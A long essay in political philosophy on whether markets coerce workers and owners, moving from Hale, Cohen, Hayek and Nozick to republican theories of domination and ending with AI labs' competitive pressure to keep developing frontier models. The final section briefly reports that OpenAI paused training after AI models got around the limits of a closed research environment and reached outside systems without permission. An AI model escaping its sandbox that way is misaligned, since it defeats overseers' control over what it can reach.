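Cohen thought the human contribution was easy to find. In "Capitalism, Freedom and the Proletariat", he imagines that he has nowhere to live and wants to pitch a tent in your large back garden. If he tries, the state will probably intervene on your behalf, restricting his freedom. Private property gives you the freedom to use the garden by taking the same freedom away from everyone else. People who defend private property as a system of pure liberty tend to see only the owner's freedom.

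Like the hungry man outside the granary, Tom could eat in any supermarket if a guard didn't stop him. Cohen argues that the guard is a person who interferes with Tom, and that Tom's lack of money exposes him to this interference. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen writes that everyone has a legal right to work for no one, but that most people lack the power to match this right. A structure created by past market transactions, he argues, forces them to work for "some or other person or group".

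Robert Hale, a Columbia law professor, had worked out the steps decades earlier in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent private compulsion and otherwise leave most economic matters alone. He described the protection of property as preventing non-owners from using force against owners. Hale objected that the law also forbids non-owners from touching an owner's things, even peacefully.

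Hale then considered a worker who refuses every employer's terms. All existing food has owners, so property law forbids him to eat any of it without their permission, even though no law forbids eating itself. To grow his own, he would need land, which also has owners. To make goods to sell, he would need equipment, and its owners will usually let him use it only if he gives up any claim to the product. Each owner can lift the ban on a particular loaf, field or machine, but has no reason to do so for a man without money. Hale concluded that the law coerces the man into wage work "under penalty of starvation", unless he can produce his own food.

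Hale thought that workers coerce employers as well. An employer who pays more than his workers need to stay alive does so either out of generosity or because he fears they will leave, in which case he is giving in to a threat. Customers also threaten to withhold their money, and owners their goods. Even someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying release from a legal duty not to eat them. Hale concluded that each person's income depends on how much harm they can do by withholding what they have, and how well they can bear it when others withhold things from them.

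Hale wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He thought people denied that ordinary bargaining was coercive mainly because the word sounded like an accusation.

Hale did, however, agree with Hayek that coercion comes from a human will. A slave-owner who feeds his slaves so that they can work is responding to the facts of nature, and Hale says that if anything coerces him, it is "impersonal". An employer who pays high wages, by contrast, is responding to what his workers want and can enforce. Hale therefore found coercion in markets by pointing to people Hayek had overlooked.

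In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski (2026) objects that the argument proves too much. If a state-backed right to exclude others makes property coercive, then someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it, which he takes to be absurd. Hale might answer that a person who simply refuses isn't trying to get the patient to do anything. If she offered the kidney in return for the patient's house, she would be using his need to get the house, and calling that coercion would sound much less strange.

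Zwolinski's other objection is more damaging. If every right to refuse is coercive, we can't criticise a particular market for containing coercion, since any alternative would contain it too. We would have to ask how important the lost options are, what else people could do, and how directly somebody controls them. Hale could accept that, since he wanted to stop people from settling economic questions with the word "coercion". But it is a problem for those who use his argument to show that capitalism is especially coercive.

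Hayek's best reply to Hale is that a single employer can threaten Tom with much less than he would lose if nobody hired him. Suppose the warehouse pays $2,400 a month and a bakery across the road would pay him $2,350. The warehouse manager can threaten to make him $50 a month worse off. If every employer turned him away, he would lose the whole $2,400, but no single employer can threaten that. Hale himself says that an employer's threat works only to the extent that other jobs are hard to find. Hayek concludes from the $50 that nobody has much power over Tom, while Marx concludes from the $2,400 that Tom has to work for somebody.

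That leaves the state, which does enforce the rules that keep Tom from the food. Hayek would repeat that general laws subject Tom to nobody's will, and indeed no legislator has heard of him. But a legislator can easily foresee what property law will do to people who own nothing, and Marx described some who wanted that effect. The general rule also gives each owner the right to decide who may use his property and on what terms. A worker can plan around the rule against taking bread, as Hayek says, but he can't be sure what the bread's owners will ask for it.

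This reply to Hayek shows that the comparison with a flood is misleading. People can change the rules that leave Tom hungry in front of a full shop, so it makes sense to ask them to justify those rules, even if they never meant to send him to the warehouse. The reply does not show that property is worse than the alternatives. Common ownership would also need rules and guards, and somebody would have to decide who used the garden.

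### The last two people to marry

Nozick accepts that other people's actions limit a person's options, but thinks this makes a choice involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines 26 men and 26 women who want to marry and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The two most popular people choose each other, then the next two, and so on. The last man and the last woman can marry each other or nobody. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but nobody wronged them by marrying someone else, so Nozick says that if they marry, they do so voluntarily.

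He applies this to a worker who must take an unattractive job or starve. If the employers, landowners and other workers all acted within their rights, the worker chooses voluntarily, however bad the alternative is. On his view, whether removing an option makes the worker's choice involuntary depends on whether the person who removed it had a right to do so.

Cohen replied with the example of a justly imprisoned criminal. The police, judge and jailer all had the right to do what they did. On Nozick's account, it seems to follow that the criminal is not forced to be in prison. That is plainly false, because he cannot leave, whether or not he deserves to be there.

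In another of Cohen's examples, a villager has a right of way across a farm, and the farmer blocks it with a fence, so the villager is forced to go round. On a second farm, the farmer has only been tolerating people who take a short cut, and he has a good reason to put up his fence. Walkers there have no grounds for complaint, but they too are forced to go round, since both fences stop people from crossing the fields.

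Hale had already pointed out the circularity of such definitions in 1923. He imagined a driver who tells a pedestrian "Pay me a thousand dollars" and promises in return to be careful not to hit him. Braking would help the pedestrian, but most people would call the driver's proposal a threat because he has a duty to brake anyway. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, even one that allows slavery. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, we have to decide whether the pressure is wrong before we can call it coercive, so we can't then condemn it because it is coercive.

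Defending private property by saying that it leaves people free is circular in the same way. On the moralised account, Tom is free only if the supermarket has a right to its food, but the defence was supposed to establish that owners have such rights.

In Nozick's defense, whether an agreement binds someone does seem to depend partly on whether somebody wrongfully put them in a position where they had to sign. If a contract were void whenever a person had no acceptable alternative to signing it, the warehouse would owe Tom nothing for his first month's work, and a patient who agrees to an operation because he will die without it would not have consented. But whether someone had a choice is a different question, because a patient can be forced to have the operation and also give valid consent to it.

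Hayek mostly sides with Cohen here. He counts punishment as coercion even when it is justified, so he can accept that the state coerces the criminal. His reason for dismissing Tom's complaint is that none of the people who limited Tom's options meant to make him do anything. That avoids Nozick's circular reasoning, although Hayek came closer to it again in 1961, when he explained the oasis case by appealing to what the settlers had a right to count on.

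### Domination without a master

But intentions may be the wrong thing to look for. Republicans hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. If they are right, somebody with unchecked power over Tom could make him unfree without ever threatening him. The best-known republican, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks a well-run market protects people from such power.

In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit argues that the results of many people's separate dealings are rather like the natural environment. They can leave someone with fewer or more expensive options, and that can be a reason to help, but they don't put the person under anyone's control. A worker who can easily find another job need not fear a manager's bad temper. In "Market Freedom as Antipower" (2013), Taylor goes further, arguing that competition restrains market power, could in the limit abolish it, and so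 helps to make people free in the republican sense.

Pettit still works with the idea of power held by other people. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares domination with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea of subordination. Kolodny's ideal is to have "no other individual as master". The two philosophers disagree about how to describe a bad relationship between people, and neither ideal obviously applies to a wage that nobody sets.

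Other republicans think it should. William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reads *Capital* as a republican book. On his interpretation, everyone who lives by selling things is at the mercy of what others decide to buy, and the buyers never have to give their reasons or listen to objections. A peasant might at least argue with a lord, but a kettle-maker can't argue with 500 customers. Roberts therefore counts dependence on the market itself as domination, for owners as well as workers.

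Vrousalis's account of structural domination in *The Capitalist Cage* keeps the dominators and the dominated but adds "regulators", the roles and norms that uphold the relation between them. A slave-owner, for example, needs neighbours who will return a runaway. An employer's power similarly depends on police who protect the factory and landlords who expect rent. He argues that capitalism gives a group collective power without requiring its members to act jointly.

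Suppose that a town's 30 landlords each refuse tenants who have no references. A newcomer without references will have to sleep outside, even though the landlords have never met and none of them thinks they have power over anybody. Their power is collective in the sense that the newcomer's situation depends on what they all do, whether or not they have a plan.

Recent writers disagree about how far domination depends on people who dominate. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) goes furthest in removing them, arguing that institutions themselves dominate, so that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. That seems to mistake the source of a power for its holder. A master would have little power over his slaves if the law did not support him, but he is the one who can sell them. *Slavery with extra steps* (2024) stays closer to the original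 model of a master's power over a slave, and argues that republicans can extend it to count market relations as dominating. The philosopher Miikka Jaarte defends a position in between, on which a collective of people dominates even though there may be no dominating agent. He applies it to democratic capitalist states. One can imagine a government that drops a tax because thousands of investors would each move their money abroad, without any of them trying to influence it.

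Dorothea Gädeke, who gives a structural account of domination, argues that a mugger does not dominate his victim if his power comes only from a chance meeting in a dark street. To dominate someone, he would need a position that social structures regularly support. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Icardi argues that this version of republicanism escapes some of Kolodny's objections. If Gädeke is right, Hayek's clearest example of coercion involves no domination, which is a reason to expect that domination can also occur without coercion.

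In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli doubts that any of this identifies what is wrong with capitalism. She divides her opponents into those, like Vrousalis, who say that owners dominate by intentionally supporting the institution of private property, and those, like Roberts, who see domination as more impersonal. She rejects the claim that owners dominate workers merely because they can decide on their own whether to offer jobs, and on what terms.

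Hayek would reply that power is much less dangerous when nobody can direct it. The 30 landlords can't use the newcomer's need to make her change her religion or apologise to one of them, because another landlord would still take her if she had references. The kind master can compel either whenever he likes. Marx wrote, in a passage that Mau quotes, that chains held the Roman slave while "invisible threads" bind the wage-labourer to his owner. Hayek could accept that these threads exist and point out that nobody controls them.

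This is a good reply as long as employers want different things. But suppose all four warehouses in Tom's town make their packers wait 15 unpaid minutes after each shift while a guard searches their bags. Over 240 working days, that comes to 60 hours. The managers have not conspired. Each adopted the rule to save money and would dismiss a packer who refused to wait. Tom can leave any warehouse, but only for another with the same rule.

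Here someone threatens Tom in order to get him to do something. Hayek relied on other job opportunities to protect workers from such threats. Tom can earn a living as a packer in four places, but all of them require the unpaid wait. Competition protects him from one manager's whims but gives him little protection from a demand that all the managers make. Pettit's defence of markets has the same weakness, because the right to leave is of little use to a worker who will get the same order at the next place.

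Hayek could answer that one of the warehouses would eventually drop the searches to attract better packers. That may well happen when packers are scarce, but a manager who gets 50 applicants for every job doesn't need to attract anyone.

### Independence or options

These arguments draw on two reasons for caring about freedom. We may want nobody else to be in charge of us, or we may want to be able to do a good range of things. Bryan's (2022) account of the radical republicans in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* shows how the two get mixed up. The republicans say that workers have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour, which is a point about options, and that this exposes workers to possible interference, which is a point about independence. Bryan finds both parts of the claim unclear.

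Hayek chose independence. In the first chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, he says that a courtier who lives in luxury at his prince's beck and call may be much less free than a poor peasant. He also thinks a penniless vagabond is freer than a conscript with regular meals. If freedom means independence, Hayek is right that a flood cannot reduce it. Tom's hunger would then reduce his freedom only if somebody could use that hunger to direct him.

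We can test whether independence is all we care about by changing one thing at a time. Suppose two clerks have the same pay and hours, but one would lose her job if she criticised the owner's politics, though she has no wish to. Most people would say she is less free than the other, so independence matters even when it doesn't affect what someone does. Now suppose two peasants each own their land and take orders from nobody. A drought leaves one working 14 hours a day to stay alive, while the other has a good well and free afternoons. Hayek would say the second is better off but no freer. Many people would say he is freer too, because he can decide what to do with half of his day.

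This dispute is about more than a word, because Hayek gives a reason for valuing independence. He says coercion is bad because it stops people from using their minds and knowledge for their own aims. The peasant who works 14 hours a day can't do much of that either. He may know how to build a better plough but never have a free afternoon to try it. So Hayek's reason for protecting people from the will of others is also a reason to care how many options they have, though he is right that another person's will is the more persistent obstacle. Anyone who values options also has reason to want independence, because a master can take those options away at any time.

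Waheed Hussain's *Living with the Invisible Hand* raised a problem that does not fit neatly under either heading. According to Franklin-Hall's *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (2025), Hussain thought that markets coordinate production well but draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement, which makes markets potentially "authoritarian". When kettle wages fall and warehouse wages rise, for example, workers move without anyone having to persuade them that the town needs more packers than kettle-makers. Hayek would regard that as an advantage, since nobody knows enough to explain all such changes. A worker can still decide for herself whether the extra money is worth the move, but only if she can afford to stay where she is.

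If only independence matters, the question about Tom is whether any person, or several people who want the same thing from him, can make use of his need. If options matter too, his need has already made him less free, and finding out who caused it tells us whom to blame or which rules to change. The case for counting options is stronger because Hayek's own explanation of why freedom matters supports it. But this does not show that the market coerced Tom, and saying that it did makes it harder to distinguish a warehouse that pays the going wage from one that threatens to sack him for how he votes.

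## Can owners and firms be forced by competition?

If Tom Reyes is less free because he has to sell his labour, Ruth Marlow, who dismissed him, might be less free too, because she has to keep her money in a business that can match Brightwell's prices. Hillel Steiner and Jan Narveson, two political philosophers with libertarian sympathies, raised this objection to Cohen. They argued that if having no choice but to sell one's labour makes a worker unfree, then having no choice but to invest makes a capitalist unfree too. Anyone who accepts this can no longer claim that only workers are unfree in this way.

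Marxists disagree about how to reply. Cohen rejected the comparison, but others accept much of it because they read Marx as saying that capital rules everyone, including its owners.

### Does a capitalist have to invest?

Cohen first replied that very rich owners don't have to invest, because they can live on what they have. Someone with $20 million who earned nothing on it could spend $400,000 a year for 50 years. That is an acceptable alternative by Cohen's test, because living on $400,000 a year is not particularly bad.

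Most owners have much less. The $60,000 that Marlow Kettles holds in reserve would support its owner, Ruth Marlow, for a year or two at most. But Cohen pointed out that people like her could take a job instead. She has run a factory and could probably manage someone else's. So need forces her, at most, either to invest or to work, while a worker without capital can only work.

A Marxist can consistently offer wage labour as an acceptable way out for Ruth while complaining that Tom is forced into it. Tom is forced to take a job because going hungry is so bad, whether the job is good or bad, and Cohen thought people could be forced to do things they enjoy.

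More trouble comes from Cohen's claim that most British workers could open a small business if they tried. If Tom could become a shopkeeper and a shopkeeper could become a packer, then each has an alternative and neither has to stay where they are. Steiner and Narveson would be right that individual workers and small owners are in much the same position, but neither would be forced.

A defender of the comparison might say that Ruth stops being a capitalist once she takes a job, so a capitalist, *as a capitalist*, does have to invest. Cohen answered that the capitalist as capitalist is an abstraction, and that freedom belongs to the human being. A bus conductor, as a conductor, has to collect fares, but she can resign. Likewise, the Marxist complaint was never just that wage workers, as wage workers, have to sell their labour.

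Cohen's remaining reply is that owners could all give up their capital, but workers cannot all leave wage labour. He measures a group's collective unfreedom by the share of its members who could leave together, and a smaller share means less freedom. If a town's 50 owners all decided to sign their firms over to their staff, none would prevent another from doing so, so the share is 50 out of 50. For 2,000 workers with one empty shop between them, it is one in 2,000.

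The owners could object, correctly, that they can't all *sell*, because the price would collapse if 50 firms came on the market in the same week. But they could all give their firms away, which doesn't require a buyer, so the objection shows only that they can't all leave with their wealth intact.

This reply is better than the others because it doesn't depend on how rich or employable a particular owner is. But it shows only that owners are free to stop being owners, and someone who is free to give up a business may still have very little freedom in how to run it. Ruth was talking about running her kettle firm, not about owning it, when she said that she had no choice but to dismiss 20 people.

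### Capital without capitalists

In *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, a set of drafts for *Capital*, Marx uses the abstraction that Cohen distrusted, in which the capitalist functions as "capital" and the worker as "labour". Marx says the compulsion in their relation arises from their different economic functions, not from "any personal relations of domination and dependence".

This is a sensible way to explain what businesses do. If we want to predict whether a mill owner will lengthen the working day, knowing his rivals' costs may help more than knowing his character. But Cohen wanted to know what else the owner could have done with his life, which this kind of explanation doesn't address.

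The historian and social theorist Moishe Postone focused on the impersonal side of Marx's theory. In *The Current Crisis and the Anachronism of Value*, he argues that capitalism is at bottom "a historically unique abstract form of domination", and that Marxists have been wrong to explain it mainly by private property and class rule. In Marx's theory, a product's value depends on how much labour time producers normally need to make it. Postone calls this normal time a "compelling norm" because producers have to keep to it to get full value for their work.

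Marx illustrates the norm with a trade that goes from making 12 articles a day to 24. A day's labour at the normal pace adds six shillings of value, or threepence an article once everyone makes 24. Someone who still makes 12 works just as long but adds only three shillings. Nobody ordered him to speed up, and the loss is the same whether he works for himself or for an owner.

In Platypus' interview *Marx after Marxism*, Postone says that peasants who got rid of their aristocrats could own their plots and live off them. But if people get rid of the capitalists, he says, "you are not getting rid of capital", and social domination will continue.

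The radical J. F. Bray made a similar-sounding claim in 1839, in a passage that Marx quotes. Bray wrote that if every capitalist in the United Kingdom died at once, not a particle of capital would disappear with them. By capital he meant food, tools and machines, and he thought this proved that workers needed capital but not capitalists. Postone means the pressure to keep up with the norm, so his version is much less encouraging.

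We can test Postone's claim by supposing that Ruth had given her firm to its 40 workers before Brightwell cut its price. At $30 a kettle, they would have $112,000 a month to share after paying for materials, rent and the loan, or $2,800 each. If they matched Brightwell's price of $25, they would have $62,000, or $1,550 each. Their income would fall by 45% even though they owned the firm themselves, so Postone is right that the pressure doesn't depend on having a capitalist owner.

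But the 40 would respond to it differently. Brightwell's method takes half the hours, so they could all stay and work half the week for $1,550 a month. Or 20 could leave, and the rest would earn $3,100 each. They might argue bitterly, but the people who would lose their jobs would have a vote. Ownership changes who decides how to respond to the price of kettles and who bears the loss, even though it doesn't change the price itself. Postone's account makes this easy to overlook because it treats class as secondary.

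His historical evidence is also open to other explanations. He notes that capitalist and Communist countries went through similar phases in the twentieth century, with state-centred economies rising after the First World War and declining from the early 1970s. He infers that general constraints limited what governments could do. They may have, but the countries also shared two world wars and much of the same technology.

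Mau (2019), in *Mute Compulsion*, objects to a related claim in Postone's main book, that officials could in principle enforce the norm without a market. Mau argues that state coercion would then replace the mute compulsion of the market, and that it is hard to see why this would still count as impersonal domination. Mau also doubts that we should call such a society capitalist.

When one producer finds a way to save labour, Mau writes, the others have to copy it, move to another trade, work more or perish. He concludes that competition is a form of power to which everyone is subject. He cites Marx's view that capitalists bear "the yoke of the capital-relation" no less than workers do, but adds that the market's power affects the two groups very differently.

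Mau separates the two kinds of pressure by imagining a society in which a ruling class holds all the means of production, divided among independent units like great estates. Each unit produces only for its own people. Workers own nothing and receive food and housing instead of wages, but they may move to whichever unit treats them best. They must still serve some owner. However, falling prices do not threaten an owner whose fields are badly run, because he sells nothing.

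So workers can depend on owners even where no one produces for a market. Mau thinks an economy in which nearly everything is for sale can't exist without that dependence, because it needs people who have to sell their labour. This suggests a better answer to Steiner and Narveson than saying that owners can always get a job. Owners may well be compelled by their rivals, but workers have rivals for jobs and also have nothing to live on except their wages.

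The two groups also do different things under pressure. Mau quotes the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood's observation that competition compels capitalists to control production more closely than any earlier ruling class did. A foreman may hate having to shout at workers, but he isn't in the same position as they are. Palermo likewise holds that competition is an external law for each capitalist and a source of power for capitalists as a class. Both claims can be true, because each kettle maker would prefer to have no rivals, but all of them gain when 50 people apply for every job.

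Competition doesn't compel everyone who takes part in it. A farmer who lives on what she grows and sells a few spare cabbages can ignore a fall in the price of cabbages. Ruth can't ignore a fall in the price of kettles, because her firm sells nothing else and has bills to pay every month. Mau says economists are wrong to think the market transmits information, and that it really transmits "compulsory commands". But a lower price is information to the farmer and close to a command to Ruth, because the farmer could manage longer without the money.

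Mau's word "perish" hides a similar difference. Firms often perish in competition, but their owners usually survive.

### Whose ruin?

A company is legally separate from the people who own and run it, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. So a company can close while its founder remains rich and its managers find other work. When someone says that a firm had to cut jobs or face ruin, we need to ask whether its owners and managers would have been ruined too.

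The statement is roughly true of Marlow Kettles as a company. If the firm matches Brightwell's price and keeps all 40 people on full pay, its reserve will run out before the end of the second month, so it has to cut the wage bill or close.

Whether Ruth is forced to cut the wage bill depends on her personal circumstances as well as the firm's finances. Suppose she is 45 and has pledged her house as security for the firm's loan. If the firm closes, she loses her home and her income together, which is bad enough to pass Cohen's test, so she is forced to cut the wage bill. Suppose instead that she is 66, with a good pension and no mortgage or personal debts. The firm is in the same trouble, but she could close it and live comfortably, so she isn't forced to save it.

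The older Ruth could still truthfully tell the 20 people she dismisses that closing the firm would have put all 40 staff out of work. She could also tell them that, even if she had taken no profit, the firm could have afforded full pay for only 24 people at Brightwell's price, and that keeping all 40 would have meant cutting everyone's pay by 38%. "We had no choice" can mean "I would have been ruined", but it can also mean "I couldn't have saved most of your jobs without cutting everyone's pay". An owner who risks nothing herself can make the second claim. To check it, we would have to look at how each of her options would have affected the staff, because her bank statements are no evidence either way.

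The staff can lose more than anyone else when the firm closes. A kettle assembler with a week's savings will have to take almost any job she can get, though she had no part in deciding how the firm responded to Brightwell.

The answers are quite different for a bigger company with the same costs per kettle. Halden Appliances sells 100,000 kettles a month, employs 400 people and has $30 million in reserve. If it adopts Brightwell's method, charges $25 and dismisses nobody, it loses $380,000 a month at first. It could sustain that loss for more than six years.

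Halden could survive without dismissing anyone. Suppose that 40 people retire or leave at the end of each year and Halden doesn't replace them. Its monthly wage bill falls by $100,000 every year. The company loses about $11 million before making a small profit in the fifth year, and by the end of that year it has the 200 people it needs. Dismissing 200 people at the start would have left it $18 million better off over the five years. That is a lot of money, but losing it would not ruin Halden. Competition made it expensive for the company to keep its staff, but did not force it to choose between dismissing them and closing.

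Competition may still limit Halden over a longer period, because the reserve would eventually run out if it kept 200 unneeded people on full pay. But that doesn't force it to dismiss anyone now. Halden has several years to decide how its workforce will shrink, much longer than the few weeks Ruth has.

Its chief executive, Martin Cole, may have less time than the company does. If he proposes the gradual plan, the shareholders may replace him with someone who will dismiss the 200 immediately. Mau follows Marx in treating salaried managers, like owners, as "personifications" of capital. This describes the job fairly well, since a manager who won't pursue profit is unlikely to keep it. But Cole has savings and a good reputation, so losing his post would be unpleasant but not disastrous, and he isn't forced to dismiss anyone. The manager of one of Halden's factories, who has three children and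 has only worked in kettle manufacturing, might be forced to. Both managers are threatened by particular people who want something from them, whereas Ruth is threatened by customers who prefer a cheaper kettle.

That leaves the shareholders. Suppose one of them has pension savings of $50,000 spread evenly over 100 companies, including Halden. If Halden went bankrupt, she would lose $500, or 1% of her savings. Halden's founder, who sold most of his shares years ago for $40 million, would hardly notice. Neither of them needs the extra $18 million in a way that would excuse demanding it.

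Owners can also leave an industry much more easily than anyone else. Marx observed that capital tends to move wherever it earns more, whatever it produces there, though with some friction. An investor can switch from kettles to shoes in an afternoon, but a kettle factory can't start making shoes, and its workers may need years to learn another trade.

Investors who sell their Halden shares to other investors don't take money out of the company. But if enough of them sell, the share price falls, and a buyer could get control of the company cheaply, dismiss the 200 people and keep most of the reserve. The large reserve that protects Halden from Brightwell would make Halden more attractive to such a buyer.

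Cohen's test, applied to one person at a time, may therefore show that nobody who decided on the dismissals was forced to make them. The pension saver, the founder and Martin Cole weren't forced. Yet the dismissals were always likely, because anyone who held out could be replaced or bought out. Mau's account explains this better than Cohen's, but it is much less useful for finding out which of these people could have acted differently and what they would have lost by doing so.

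A whole trade can change in the same way. Suppose ten kettle makers all have comfortable savings when Brightwell cuts its price. Four copy the new method because they enjoy the business and want to stay in it. The other six dislike dismissing people, so they sell their factories to the four and retire. Within two years, every kettle on sale comes from a factory with half the staff. As Postone and Mau argue, competition has determined how people make kettles. But, as Cohen's view implies, it hasn't forced any of the ten owners to do anything, since each had an acceptable alternative.

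Makers who want to keep both their firms and their staff are in almost the reverse of Cohen's locked room, where each prisoner could leave but not all of them. No ordinary kettle maker can keep the old staffing for long while Brightwell sells at $25, but all of them could if Brightwell and any newcomers kept it too. The Staffordshire potters who petitioned for a law in 1863 seem to have seen their trade this way. A rule that binds every maker can remove this pressure from owners, at some cost to their customers, but it would still leave 2,000 workers with only one empty shop among them.

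## What AI labs say about competitive pressure, and what happens when they slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement released on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help with a problem much like the one the Staffordshire pottery owners described in 1863. The statement describes AI research accelerating as AI systems take over more of the work, and "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow that acceleration alone.

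The signers did not say what a company would lose by slowing down, or that no company could do it. Some press reports made a stronger claim. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers acknowledged that no lab "can afford" to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote in a comment that nobody is "willing to stop unilaterally". As long as a company keeps going, we can't tell from its behavior whether it can't afford to stop or would rather not. To find out, we have to look at what happened when labs did hold back.

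### Who signed, and what they asked for

By the evening of 28 July the list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and it later grew to 1,386. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's count from that evening, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff at each company.

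| Company | Signers | Employees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the staff of these companies did not sign on the first day, although many may not have heard of the statement by then. A much larger share of the best-known researchers did sign, as thezvi points out. The list is good evidence of what senior researchers were willing to say in public, but much weaker evidence of what other staff thought.

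The signers wanted the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers: "they don't want a pause".

They also disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects these and other comments, and reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight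 AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. OpenAI was cautious, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. The workers were therefore not confronting their employers.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic had made a more detailed request on 4 June. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. Favaro and Clark thought AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, and that the world should have the option to slow down or pause while safety research caught up.

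They expected Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be difficult, because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. A lab that secretly carried on while the others stopped might take the lead.

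Favaro and Clark also wrote that a pause by one lab alone "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less". It would change which company was in front but would not create the wider public deliberation that they thought was missing. So Anthropic, at least in this document, was saying that the sacrifice of stopping alone would do little good, not that it had no power to stop or that stopping would ruin it.

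### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had once promised to make that sacrifice if necessary, in the first version of its safety policy, published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the policy, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

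On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. The company cites a "collective action problem": if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without good ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

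Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could often no longer show that a model's risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest security standard in its report as "currently not possible".

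One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In the policy, Anthropic describes a world in which careful developers stop and careless ones overtake them, but writes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company changed its pledge because of pressure it expected to face. The old policy had already required it to introduce safeguards against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it did so at what it calls reasonable cost.

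Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure would be greatest.

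Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long campaigned for regulation, blames the labs for the pressure. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He argues that the companies spent years obstructing broad regulation when they could have asked legislators to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, some of the labs helped create the situation they now describe as a constraint. The charge probably fits some companies better than others, since Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped inform early laws in California, New York and the European Union.

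### A model that Anthropic didn't sell

Six weeks after changing its policy, Anthropic held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April it revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. In the first few weeks, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

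Anthropic could not easily spare Mythos Preview. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the model could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

The general public waited about two months for a model of the same class. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic must have given up some sales in the meantime, but investors don't seem to have minded. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they valued the company at almost $1 trillion in early June. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* reported that Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI in valuation. The publicity about what Mythos could do may have helped raise the valuation.

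Restricting sales also did not stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research. In March the company asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would be without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A lab that keeps a model from its customers loses revenue, but it can still use that model to build the next one. Pausing training sets a lab back more, because it also delays the next model.

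### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, each time after AI models got around the limits of a closed research environment and reached outside systems without permission.

OpenAI described the first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting until the company could move them to more secure systems.

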